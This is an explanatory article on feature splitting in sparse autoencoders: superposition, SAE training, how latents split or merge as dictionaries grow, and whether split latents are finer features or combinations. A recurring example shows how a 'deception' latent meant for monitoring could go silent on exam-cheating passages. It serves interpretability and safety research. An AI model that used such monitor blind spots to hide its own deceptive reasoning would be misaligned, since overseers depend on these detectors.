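# Feature splitting in sparse autoencoders: whether composite features silence atomic ones, and what that means for detection

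## Sparse autoencoders, feature splitting and the deception-in-exams question

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on a language model's internal activations to break them into parts a person can interpret. Each part comes from one unit of the SAE, called a latent, and researchers hope that each latent represents a single concept, such as Arabic script, legal language or deception. If so, a latent could serve as a detector. Someone could monitor the deception latent to see when the model is representing deception. Feature splitting complicates this plan. When researchers train a larger SAE on the same model, several narrower latents often replace one general latent, and it is unclear what the narrower latents represent or what happens to the general concept.

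Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher previously at FAR.AI and Apollo Research, illustrated the worry in a short forum post with a hypothetical SAE that has one latent for "deception" and another for "exam". Cheating in exams is a common subject, so the two often fire together, and training may produce a third latent for deception in the context of exams. On a passage about a student copying answers, the combined latent then fires instead of the two simpler ones. The SAE still accounts for the passage, but someone monitoring the deception latent sees no activation.

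The example is hypothetical. Heimersheim thought the mechanism plausible and asked whether anyone had tested it. He saw a second problem, which is that an SAE has a fixed number of latents, so each one used for a common combination is unavailable for some rarer concept.

### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token. This list is the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$, a point in a space with one dimension per number.

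Most work on SAEs assumes that properties of the text correspond to directions in this space. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, wrote the assumption down as a weighted sum. If features $f_1, f_2, \ldots$ are present with strengths $x_{f_1}, x_{f_2}, \ldots$, and each feature has its own direction $W_{f_i}$, the activation is

$$x_{f_1} W_{f_1} + x_{f_2} W_{f_2} + \cdots$$

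The familiar example comes from word embeddings, the vectors a model assigns to words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". Deciding whether a text is deceptive may take a lot of nonlinear computation, but only the last step, from the features to the activation vector, has to be linear.

A 512-dimensional space can hold at most 512 directions at exact right angles to one another, and a language model could presumably use far more concepts than that. Under the superposition hypothesis, the model represents concepts with directions that are almost at right angles, of which a high-dimensional space can hold a great many. This causes some interference: when one feature is active, others look slightly active too. The interference does little harm as long as most features are absent from most inputs.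 Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this with a tiny network that had to store five features in two dimensions. The network stored only the two most important features when the features were usually present, but stored more than two, in overlapping directions, when they were rare.

Individual neurons are therefore poor units of analysis. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, which share no single concept. SAEs are meant to recover the underlying directions instead.

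The word "feature" is hard to define. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions and warned against settling on one too early. Here, a feature is a property that the model itself represents, and an atomic feature is one that is not a combination of the model's other features. Whether "deception in exams" is a feature of a particular model is an empirical question that no definition can settle, and it is surprisingly hard to answer.

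### How a sparse autoencoder works

In the version that Bricken and colleagues trained, an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ goes through two steps. The encoder computes how strongly each latent fires:

$$\mathbf{f} = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_d) + \mathbf{b}_e\big)$$

The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the latents that fired:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_d$$

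Here $W_e$ and $W_d$ are matrices of learned weights, and $\mathbf{b}_e$ and $\mathbf{b}_d$ are learned offsets. The ReLU function replaces every negative number with zero, so a latent whose input falls below its threshold contributes nothing. Column $i$ of $W_d$ is the decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ of latent $i$, the vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction, scaled by its activation $f_i$. There are normally many more latents than dimensions. Bricken and colleagues worked on a layer of 512 neurons and trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents.

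Training adjusts all these weights to make the following loss small, averaged over billions of activation vectors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{f} \rVert_1$$

The left-hand term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, weighted by the constant $\lambda$. $\lVert \mathbf{f} \rVert_1$ is the L1 of the latents, the sum of their activation sizes. L0 is the number of active latents. If three latents fire at 2, 1 and 0.5 and the rest are at zero, L0 is 3 and L1 is 3.5. Some SAEs penalise L1, while others restrict L0 directly. With an L1 penalty, the decoder directions need a fixed length, which Bricken and colleagues set to one. Otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening every direction to compensate, without making the latents sparser.

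This loss rewards accurate reconstruction from few or weakly active latents. It has no term for whether a latent fires on every instance of the concept that a researcher later names it after. Researchers hoped that sparsity would still lead latents to match concepts, because the model's features are themselves sparse. But when one latent can replace two, the sparsity penalty favours using one, and this pressure drives Heimersheim's example.

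### Three different things called "the deception feature"

People who work with SAEs often say "the deception feature" and leave it to context which of three things they mean.

The latent's activation $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the number that the encoder computes for a given token. It is zero on most inputs, and it is what a monitoring tool would normally display. The decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a vector that stays the same whether or not the latent fires. The model's own feature, if it has one, is whatever the language model uses to represent deception, and it does not depend on the SAE.

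A latent can have an accurate decoder direction and still fail to fire on some inputs where its feature is present. The encoder determines when the latent fires and the decoder determines what it contributes, so they have separate weights. Bricken and colleagues found that latents with similar decoder directions had encoder weights that pointed further apart, which helps the SAE distinguish similar features. In a commentary published with their paper, the median cosine similarity between the encoder and decoder vectors of the same latent was only 0.5 (1 would mean the same direction, 0 a right angle).

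A small calculation shows why this matters for the exam case. Let $\mathbf{d}$ and $\mathbf{e}$ be the model's directions for deception and for exams, each of length one and at right angles to each other. A passage about cheating produces the activation $\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{d} + \mathbf{e}$. Suppose the SAE has a combined latent with decoder direction $(\mathbf{d} + \mathbf{e})/\sqrt{2}$. It fires at $\sqrt{2}$, the reconstruction is exact, and the deception latent stays at zero. Now ignore the latents and project the activation straight onto the deception direction:

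$$\mathbf{x} \cdot \mathbf{d} = \mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{d} + \mathbf{e}\cdot\mathbf{d} = 1 + 0 = 1$$

A passage with deception and no exam would give the same value. The latent fails to detect the deception even though the model's own representation of it is intact, but the latent's direction still detects it, assuming the SAE learned $\mathbf{d}$ correctly.

In real activations, many other features are active at once and few are exactly orthogonal to $\mathbf{d}$, so the projection picks up interference that the encoder's threshold would have filtered out. Nobody knows $\mathbf{d}$ in advance, either. Even so, showing that the deception latent is inactive on an input does not show that deception is undetectable there.

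### Splitting as first observed

The term feature splitting comes from Bricken and colleagues, who trained SAEs of increasing size on the same one-layer language model and compared the resulting latents. Their clearest case was base64, an encoding that writes arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The SAE with 512 latents had one latent for base64, which seemed to fire on every token of base64 strings. The SAE with 4,096 latents had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

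Of the three latents in the middle-sized SAE, one fired mostly on letters within base64 strings and another mostly on digits. The third showed no obvious pattern until the researchers decoded the strings it fired on and found ordinary readable text. Together, the three seemed to cover the same inputs as the original latent.

Their other example is the word "the" in mathematical prose. The smallest SAE had a single latent for it, which raised the model's probability for generic continuations such as "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem". The SAE with 16,384 latents had separate latents for different subjects. One for machine learning text raised the probability of "dataset" and "classifier", one for abstract algebra and topology raised that of "quotient" and "subgroup", and one for gravitation and field theory raised that of "gauge", "Lagrangian" and "spacetime". The narrower latents therefore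 differ in the predictions they support as well as in the texts that activate them. Latents could both split and merge from one SAE size to the next, so they did not form a strict tree.

Researchers have since trained SAEs on much larger models, including Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity*). Larger dictionaries capture rarer concepts, but they also leave more room for features to split.

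### Precision, recall and linear probes

Two numbers describe how well a detector works. Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. Recall is the share of true cases that it catches:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{true alarms}}{\text{all alarms}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{true alarms}}{\text{all true cases}}$$

Bricken and colleagues examined the precision and recall (which they call specificity and sensitivity) of a latent that responds to Arabic script. Arabic script made up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active, so the latent's precision was 81%. Precision was 25% when the latent was barely active and 98% at activations above 5. A user who wants fewer false alarms can require a stronger activation.

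The latent's recall was weaker. In a random sample of text, it failed to fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different Arabic-script latent fired on those instances instead. This resembles the exam problem, though it is harmless, and it already appeared in the paper that introduced splitting.

Gaps of this sort are easy to overlook. Researchers often name a latent by reading the passages on which it fires most strongly and looking for what they have in common. This checks precision but not recall, because those passages never include the ones where the latent should have fired and did not. Overall recall can also hide the gap. If a deception latent fires on 800 of 1,000 deceptive passages, misses the 200 about exams, and fires on nothing else, its precision is 100% and its recall is 80%, but its recall on exams is zero. Lowering the alarm threshold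 would not help, because the ReLU has already set the activation to zero. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) raises the same concern about using latents as classifiers, and singles out bias and deceptive behaviour as cases where a user needs to know that a latent tracks the whole of a concept.

To find out whether a latent has missed something that was there to find, researchers need a second detector. The usual choice is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations that people have labelled, for instance as deceptive or honest. It learns a weight vector $\mathbf{w}$ and an offset $b$, and outputs a probability

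$$p = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. An SAE trains without labels and may turn up concepts nobody thought to look for. A probe needs labels and finds only what they mark. If the probe catches the exam cases and the latent does not, the information was present in the activations and the fault lies with the latent. The inference has limits, because a probe will exploit anything that separates the labelled examples, including properties that merely accompany deception in that dataset.

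A probe's weight vector can also differ from the model's feature direction, even when the probe works perfectly. Heimersheim (StefanHex) explains why in *StefanHex's Shortform*, using an example from the paper *Geometry of Truth*. True and false statements produce activations that differ by a shift along a truth direction. The activations also vary along another direction that is unrelated to truth but not at right angles to the truth direction. The best classifier tilts away from the truth direction to cancel out this irrelevant variation. Subtracting the average "false" activation from the average "true" one recovers the truth direction in this simple setting, but makes a worse classifier. So a latent's decoder direction and a probe's weight vector for "deception" can differ somewhat without either being wrong.

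### What split latents are, and whether the general one still works

One question in Heimersheim's example is what the narrower latents are. They might be finer features of the model that a small SAE had to lump together. They might be combinations of atomic features, produced by the sparsity penalty, as the forum post *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* argues. Or a specific latent may have absorbed part of a general one, so that "deception" still has its own latent, but that latent doesn't fire in some cases of deception. Researchers are also still testing the hypothesis that a set of atomic features exists at all. *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tries to formalise this hypothesis and derive checkable consequences.

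The other question is whether the general latent, or failing that its direction, can still detect deception. Knowing what split latents are doesn't by itself answer this. If they are combinations, the general latent may not fire even though its direction is still usable, as in the calculation above. If they are real finer features, a large SAE may contain no general deception latent, and monitoring would require finding every narrow one and tracking them together.

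We can't tell from geometry whether split latents are finer features or combinations of features. Their decoder directions tend to be at small angles to one another, and Bricken and colleagues saw them form tight clusters, but every account predicts this. If split latents are finer features, the model places them close together because they call for similar outputs. For example, two kinds of mathematical "the" should both make a noun likely. If they are combinations, they are close because they share an ingredient. Suppose deception in exams is $(\mathbf{d}+\mathbf{e})/\sqrt{2}$ and deception in politics is $(\mathbf{d}+\mathbf{p})/\sqrt{2}$, with $\mathbf{d}$, $\mathbf{e}$ and $\mathbf{p}$ at right angles. The two combinations have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and a larger share of $\mathbf{d}$ in each would raise it.

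Algebra cannot distinguish the two views either, because any two nearby vectors can each be written as their average plus a remainder, whether or not the model uses that average. Evidence that split latents are combinations therefore has to show more than closeness. A small set of directions should reconstruct many different split latents, using only a few directions for each, and those directions should be meaningful on their own. Heimersheim suggested a similar test, checking whether a sparse linear combination of other latents' directions can reproduce a split latent, though he was not sure how easy it would be to carry out.

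## First position: split latents are finer features that the model really has

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that, with a dictionary of unlimited size, splitting would end in an idealised set of features, and that these would be the model's own. On this view, many of the model's features are similar, and it stores them in directions only a small angle apart. An SAE with 512 latents has too few to give each feature its own, so it learns one less specific latent that roughly covers a group of similar features. A larger SAE can tell them apart. If this is right, "deception in exams" may be something the model represents in its own right, and the "deception" latent of a small SAE is a coarse approximation of many such features.

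### Why a model might keep a hundred versions of "the"

If the conjecture is right, the model seems to use more features than it needs. One of the larger SAEs that Bricken and colleagues trained has over a hundred latents that respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different context. A model could presumably have one feature for "the" and one for physics, and activate both when "the" appears in a physics text. They call this a compositional code. They had not expected to find a local code, which has a separate feature for every pair of word and context.

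Their argument for the local code is about prediction. In a one-layer model, each active feature adds to the scores of the candidate next words. Under a compositional code, the score of a word $w$ after "the" in a physics text is

$$s(w) = s_{\text{the}}(w) + s_{\text{physics}}(w)$$

so the boost that "the" gives to "Lagrangian" has to be the same in a physics paper as in a recipe. A separate feature for "the" in physics removes that restriction and allows sharper predictions. This would be a reason for the language model itself to keep the pairs apart, whatever the SAE's sparsity penalty does.

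Some of the odder latents fit this position. The base64 latent that fires on digits promotes much the same continuations as the one that fires on letters, except that it gives digits a much lower score. Bricken and colleagues attribute this to the tokenizer, which would have merged two adjacent digits into one token, so a lone digit can't have another digit after it. The model needs that distinction to predict well, and no researcher had thought to look for it. The team was also puzzled by latents in their small SAEs that fired on every instance of a single token, such as a "P" at the start of a word, because the model could learn which tokens tend to follow "P" without using this layer. In a larger SAE they found many "P" latents, each with its own contexts and its own effect on the predictions, which is a more sensible use of the layer.

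I wouldn't call any of this proof, and neither did they.

A latent whose direction was the sum of a "the" direction and a physics direction would also promote "Lagrangian", so we can't distinguish a local code from a compositional one by looking at a list of promoted words. We would need to find an effect on the scores that differs from the sum of the two parts' effects. Bricken and colleagues conceded that local codes are sparser and that the L1 penalty may push SAEs too far towards them. They claimed only that the model's own code is local to some extent. *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* uses the same splitting data as evidence for composites.

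A comparison between models gives the conjecture some further support. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on two one-layer models that differed in their random seeds, then matched each latent to its closest counterpart in the other SAE. The median correlation between matched latents' activations was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the models' neurons. Random artefacts would not recur this way across seeds, but a systematic artefact of the sparsity penalty might.

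### Rarer concepts need larger dictionaries

In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco latent in an SAE with about 1 million latents, two in an SAE with 4 million and eleven in one with 34 million. The two larger SAEs also had a group of earthquake latents with no nearby counterpart in the smallest. So the extra latents represent new concepts as well as finer versions of old ones.

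Even the largest SAE was far from complete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them. To search for a concept, they gave the model a prompt that mentioned it, took the five most active latents and had Claude write an explanation of each. A human rater then judged whether any of the explanations described that concept specifically.

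*Scaling Monosemanticity* tested whether a concept's frequency predicts whether it has its own latent, using 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Common concepts almost always had one and rare concepts usually did not. For an SAE with $N$ latents that ever fire, a concept had an even chance of having its own latent at a frequency slightly below $1/N$. The largest SAE had about 12 million such latents, so its threshold was a little under one mention per 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion such latents.

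We would expect this from limited resolution if the model has a long list of features and larger SAEs reach further down it. Heimersheim suspects that common combinations use up the slots, which would also explain the gaps.

The threshold alone can't show which of these readings is correct. Templeton and colleagues speculate about a link to Zipf's law, under which the $n$th most common item has a frequency of about $c/n$ for some constant $c$. If an SAE gave its $N$ latents to the $N$ most common concepts, the threshold would be $c/N$. If a fixed share $q$ of the latents went to combinations instead, it would be $c/((1-q)N)$. Both are proportional to $1/N$, so $q$ can't be calculated without an independent estimate of $c$.

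A sparse autoencoder can also represent a concept that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together specify New York City. If combinations of latents can represent rare concepts, they might represent common ones too.

### When the feature is a surface

In one variant of the conjecture, the model's real feature has more than one dimension, so it is neither the general latent nor any of the narrow ones. Bricken and colleagues already suspected that some features are like this. If such a feature is a curved surface, it may have no unique description in terms of finitely many directions. Splitting could then continue for as long as the dictionary grows, and there might be no correct number of features.

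In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) call a feature with several dimensions reducible if some rotation splits it into parts that are statistically independent, such as the latitude and longitude of a place, or parts that don't occur together, such as dog breeds that each have their own direction. Otherwise it is irreducible. Real data never satisfy these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measured degrees of reducibility, for example by how often some coordinate is near zero while the feature is active.

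"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" searched for irreducible features by clustering similar SAE decoder directions, then reconstructing activations from one cluster at a time. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century each appeared in order around a circle. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

Two directions are enough to span the plane of a circle, but most points on the circle then need a larger total activation than they would with a latent of their own. A point of length one at angle $\theta$ needs activations of size $|\cos\theta|$ and $|\sin\theta|$, which add up to 1.41 at 45 degrees. A latent that points straight at it needs an activation of only 1. The penalty therefore favours many latents spread around the circle, each covering its own arc.

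Mistral 7B also uses the circle. On prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", Engels and colleagues replaced the day's position on the circle with another day's and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. The circle also represents times between the days, with "very late" on a given day lying towards the next day. This matters for splitting because seven isolated points would need only seven latents.

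Engels and colleagues examined 1,000 clusters in GPT-2 and found few they could interpret as irreducible features. They could not tell whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

### How many latents a surface needs

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out what single-direction latents cost when a feature has $d$ dimensions. Suppose its activations have length $t$, the reconstruction error may not exceed $\varepsilon$, and at most $k$ latents may work together on any one input. If $k$ is smaller than $d$ and the feature fills at least a small patch of directions in its space, the number of latents $N$ must satisfy

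$$N \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

where $C$ depends on $d$, $k$ and the size of the patch. With one latent at a time and an allowed error of 10%, the bracket is 10 and the exponent is $d-1$. A circle is cheap: 32 evenly spaced latents will do. For a six-dimensional feature, the power of ten is already 100,000. At a fixed error and a fixed $k$, that term grows exponentially with the dimension.

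The bound applies only when $k$ is smaller than $d$, because once $k$ reaches $d$, $d$ latents can reconstruct the feature perfectly. SAEs commonly allow dozens of active latents per token, so the bound doesn't require one to split a circle, which has only two dimensions. It matters when features have many dimensions or few latents can be active. Dalili and Mahdavi saw this on synthetic data with a TopK SAE, which keeps only a fixed number of the most active latents on each input. When they cut that number from 64 to 32, the number of latents that accounted for 90% of a 16-dimensional feature's reconstruction rose from about 32 to about 647, and the reconstruction got worse. For a four-dimensional feature, the count stayed near 8.

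Their other result concerns the L1 penalty, and it applies even to a circle. Take an SAE that already has latents along two perpendicular directions $\mathbf{v}_1$ and $\mathbf{v}_2$, and an input with a sizeable positive amount of each. The penalty makes it optimal to shrink both activations by $\lambda$, which leaves an error of

$$\mathbf{r} = \lambda(\mathbf{v}_1 + \mathbf{v}_2)$$

If we now add a latent along the diagonal, $(\mathbf{v}_1+\mathbf{v}_2)/\sqrt{2}$, its overlap with the error is $\lambda\sqrt{2}$, while activating it slightly adds only $\lambda$ per unit of activation to the sparsity penalty. The loss therefore falls, even though the SAE could already express everything the new latent can. Dalili and Mahdavi prove this for two or more dimensions and for any added direction within the feature's space that isn't one of the originals. They also show that a spare latent that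 duplicates an existing one lowers the loss by rotating slightly away from it. This is a plausible explanation for why larger dictionaries keep splitting features. The proof assumes a single feature in isolation and ideal activations, and it doesn't cover TopK SAEs.

This result explains why latents settle between existing directions, but it leaves open whether the plane contained one feature or two. The same arithmetic works if $\mathbf{v}_1$ is deception and $\mathbf{v}_2$ is exams, because the diagonal latent only needs inputs on which both are strong. The irreducibility test could help answer this. It should classify deception and exams as reducible, because many deceptive passages don't involve exams.

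### What to monitor if this is right

If the general deception latent was only a summary of the narrow ones, a larger SAE loses no information by dropping it, and the detector should use all the narrow latents together. One way to find them is to cluster the decoder directions, as Engels and colleagues did.

Families can be large. In an SAE on Mistral 7B, Dalili and Mahdavi found 77 latents that respond to the names of months. The 12 that contributed most to the representation of months supplied only 28% of the group's activation on those names. False alarms also add up across a family. If each of 50 latents fires wrongly on one token in 100,000, the family could fire wrongly on as many as one in 2,000.

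The frequency threshold is a more serious problem for a safety monitor. If a kind of deception were too rare to have its own latent, a monitor using the whole family of latents would miss it unless a neighbouring latent happened to fire on it, and rare kinds are the ones people would most like to catch.

For a multi-dimensional feature, a monitor could measure how much of the activation lies in the space the latents span, instead of checking each latent. The circles may allow a simpler method, because Engels and colleagues describe the overall shape as a cone, with one further direction that tracks intensity. That direction might detect "some day of the week", even in an SAE that has a latent for every day but none for days in general.

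### Different seeds, different latents

If SAEs uncover features that the model really has, two SAEs trained on the same activations ought to find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed that sets their initial weights, then paired off their latents. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its partner. Two SAEs with about 33,000 latents shared 42% of them on the small model Pythia 160M, and two with 131,000 latents shared 30% on Llama 3 8B. An earlier post by their research group, EleutherAI, gave 53% for the same Pythia layer and SAE size.

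Many of the unshared latents were clearly interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its similarity to its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. Overlap also fell as the SAEs grew, which is hard to reconcile with a conjecture about what dictionaries converge on. By contrast, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports a 93.3% match between retrained SAEs with only 15 latents.

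If the finer features are real, runs could still differ because the model has far more features than any of these SAEs has latents, so each run picks up a different sample of the rare ones. Consistent with this, the rarest latents were the least shared. But with nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. That share fell slowly as Paulo and Belrose added seeds, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted better than one that reaches zero. If the runs were sampling a finite list, the share should eventually reach zero, though nine seeds is not many to extrapolate from. Agreement also depended on the type of SAE, and was higher for SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, like the ones behind the original conjecture, than for TopK SAEs.

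A better answer, available on the multi-dimensional variant, is that two SAEs can cover the same surface with differently placed latents. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this with 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. Most latents reappeared in either nearly every run or almost none. The unstable latents pointed in different directions from run to run, but together they spanned much the same space. Removing four times as many unstable latents as stable ones still did less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions.

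This supports the variant less than it first appears to. The shared space of the unstable latents has an effective dimension of about 60% of the full activation space, compared with 80% for the stable ones, so it is not a small surface. Circles could not produce the mismatches either. With four or more evenly spaced latents on a circle, any direction in its plane lies within 45 degrees of one of them, giving a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, which would count as a match. If multi-dimensional features cause the instability, they must have at least three dimensions.

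Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the stable latents fire more often and are more likely to represent phrases and broad groups of meanings, while the unstable ones tend to respond to word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. A latent for a broad concept like deception may therefore depend less on the seed than the overall percentages suggest, but a latent for deception in one unusual setting is more likely to be unstable, because latents that fire rarely tend to be less stable.

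## Second position: split latents are combinations of atomic features

Narrow latents might differ between retrained SAEs because many of them are not features of the model. Demian Till argued for this view in the February 2024 forum post *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*. In his account, the model's atomic features often occur together, and the sparsity penalty leads an SAE to give common combinations their own latents. Different training runs could then learn different combinations.

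Till's example has three features and an SAE with three latents. Features 1 and 2 are common and often occur together, while feature 3 is rare. Ideally, each feature would get one latent. If feature 3 is rare enough, Till expects one latent for feature 1 alone, one for feature 2 alone, and one for the two together. When features 1 and 2 occur together, the SAE then activates one latent instead of two. But feature 3 has no latent, so the SAE reconstructs it badly, and someone studying the dictionary would never learn that it exists.

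### What a combination saves

In the earlier exam example, where $\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{d} + \mathbf{e}$, separate latents for deception and exams would both fire at 1, so L0 and L1 are both 2. The composite latent fires alone at $\sqrt{2}$, so L0 is 1 and L1 is about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the composite lowers the loss by $(2-\sqrt{2})\lambda$, or about $0.59\lambda$, on every input that contains both features.

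This lets us put a rough number on Till's trade. Suppose the rare feature has strength 1 and is at right angles to the others. Without a latent for it, the squared error is 1 each time it occurs. With one, the error is zero and the sparsity penalty is $\lambda$. If the joint input has frequency $p_{\text{joint}}$ and the rare feature has frequency $p_{\text{rare}}$, the composite is the better use of the slot when

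$$(2-\sqrt{2})\,\lambda\, p_{\text{joint}} > (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{rare}}$$

The combination has to be about 15 times as common as the rare feature when $\lambda = 0.1$, and about 170 times as common when $\lambda = 0.01$. These figures ignore the slight shrinkage of activations that an L1 penalty causes. Frequency gaps that large are easy to find in ordinary text. For example, "the" in mathematical prose is probably thousands of times more common than the name of any one London borough.

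A lower $\lambda$ reduces the incentive to combine atomic features, but it also weakens the pressure that was supposed to give each concept its own latent. Till doubts that any value avoids both problems, since Bricken and colleagues tried several and saw splitting at all of them.

Chanin and colleagues ran a toy experiment in which an SAE doesn't benefit from replacing atomic features with composites. They built inputs from four perpendicular features that fired independently, one with probability 0.25 and the others with probability 0.05, and trained an SAE with four latents. It recovered all four features perfectly. The most common pairs occur on only 1.25% of inputs, so every pair is rarer than the rarest feature. An SAE forms composites of independent features only if it has spare latents or if some pair is much more common than some single feature.

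Large SAEs have spare latents, and a fourth latent in Till's example would make room for feature 3, but only if features 1 and 2 always occur in the same proportions. If the proportions vary, the SAE may use the extra latent for another mixture of the same two features. For a passage with $\mathbf{x} = 2\mathbf{d} + \mathbf{e}$, separate latents give an L1 of 3, the deception latent and the equal mixture together give 2.41, and a latent for the 2:1 mixture gives 2.24. Adding the second mixture therefore reduces L1 much less than adding the first, so at some point representing a rare feature should become a better use of a latent. How soon that happens depends on how common the combination is.

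### How the encoder silences the deception latent

The composite saves nothing if the two simple latents keep firing alongside it. The encoder has to turn them off, and one of the people who replied to Till asked which weights would do that. Another commenter posted a working example. Rescaled to decoder directions of length one, it is

$$f_{\text{deception}} = \text{ReLU}(\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{e}\cdot\mathbf{x})$$

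$$f_{\text{exam}} = \text{ReLU}(\mathbf{e}\cdot\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{x})$$

$$f_{\text{both}} = \text{ReLU}\big(\sqrt{2}\,(\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{e}\cdot\mathbf{x}) - \sqrt{2}\big)$$

The deception latent subtracts the exam component from the deception component. On a passage with both at strength 1, the result is zero. The composite latent has a threshold that neither feature can pass alone at strength 1. These are the outputs for five passages:

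| Passage | Deception latent | Exam latent | Composite latent | L1 | L1 with two separate latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception 1, exam 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Deception 0, exam 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Deception 1, exam 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2 |
| Deception 1, exam 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.71 | 1.21 | 1.5 |
| Deception 0.5, exam 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.21 | 1.5 |

The reconstruction is exact in every row. In the third and fifth rows, the passage contains deception but the deception latent outputs zero. In the fourth, the latent fires at half the strength it should. So the latent outputs zero whenever the exam component is at least as strong as the deception component.

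The last two rows also show a difference between L1 and L0 as measures of sparsity. When the two features' strengths differ, two latents still fire, so the composite lowers L1 but leaves L0 at 2. An SAE that restricts L0 directly therefore benefits less from learning this composite unless the two features tend to occur at similar strengths.

These encoders are exact only if the stronger feature has strength 1. If both features have strength 0.5, all three latents output zero and the SAE misses the passage. A real SAE would have to fit its thresholds to a range of strengths, with some error.

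Neither feature implies the other, since many exams involve no cheating and deception often happens outside exams. In a parent and child pair, by contrast, the child feature never occurs without the parent.

The encoder weights of a silenced latent should also show signs of the mechanism. The deception latent's decoder direction is $\mathbf{d}$, but its encoder direction is $\mathbf{d} - \mathbf{e}$, and the cosine similarity between them is 0.71. If the latent had to stay silent in three separate contexts, the encoder would subtract three directions and the similarity would fall to 0.5, which is also the median in the commentary on *Towards Monosemanticity*. This match is weak evidence, because an encoder that only filters out interference between similar features would also differ in direction from its decoder. A more specific test would be to check whether the deception latent's encoder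 has a negative component along the exam direction.

### "The" in mathematics, reread

Bricken and colleagues took their many latents for "the" in particular contexts as evidence that the model has finely divided features. Till explains the same latents with a few ordinary features in nearly orthogonal directions: one for the token "the", one for mathematical prose and one for physics writing. "The" often occurs in each context, so the SAE learns a latent for the sum of the "the" feature and each context feature. Someone reading the passages that activate one of these latents might label it, for example, "the token 'the' in mathematical prose", which would be accurate but wouldn't show that the latent is a combination.

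On this account, splitting continues because larger SAEs have enough latents to represent rarer combinations of more features. A small SAE might have a latent for "the" plus mathematics, which covers every branch of the subject. A larger one can add a latent for "the" plus mathematics plus topology, and another for "the" plus mathematics plus abstract algebra. The broader latent then looks like a summary of the narrower ones, as it did to Bricken and colleagues, although the model may have no features at the narrower level.

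Longer combinations also reduce the L1 penalty more. Three perpendicular features at strength 1 have a total L1 of 3 as separate latents and 1.73 as a single latent, a reduction of 42%, compared with 29% for a pair. Longer combinations lie closer together as well. Two triples that share "the" and mathematics have a cosine similarity of 0.67, compared with 0.5 for two pairs that share one feature. Combinations would therefore form tighter clusters as SAEs grow.

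Till also raises the possibility that an SAE with a combination for nearly every context in which "the" occurs would no longer need a latent for "the" itself. Similarly, a small SAE might have a general deception latent with a gap for exams, and a large enough one might have no general deception latent at all. The finer-feature account predicts the same absence, but if Till is right, the model still has a deception feature, and we could try to recover its direction from what the combinations share.

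Changing the model's activations doesn't easily settle which account is correct. Till requires a true feature to have an understandable causal effect on the model's output, but he points out that a sum of two true features may also pass this test. If we add the direction for "the" plus topology, the model should make topology nouns more likely, whether or not it has a feature for the pair.

### Nine coloured shapes or six properties

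The standard illustration of the composite view, which Olah (2023) uses in *Distributed Representations*, comes from a 1989 neuroscience paper by Simon Thorpe on how neurons might represent coloured shapes. A local code has one neuron for each combination of colour and shape, while a compositional code has one for each colour and one for each shape.

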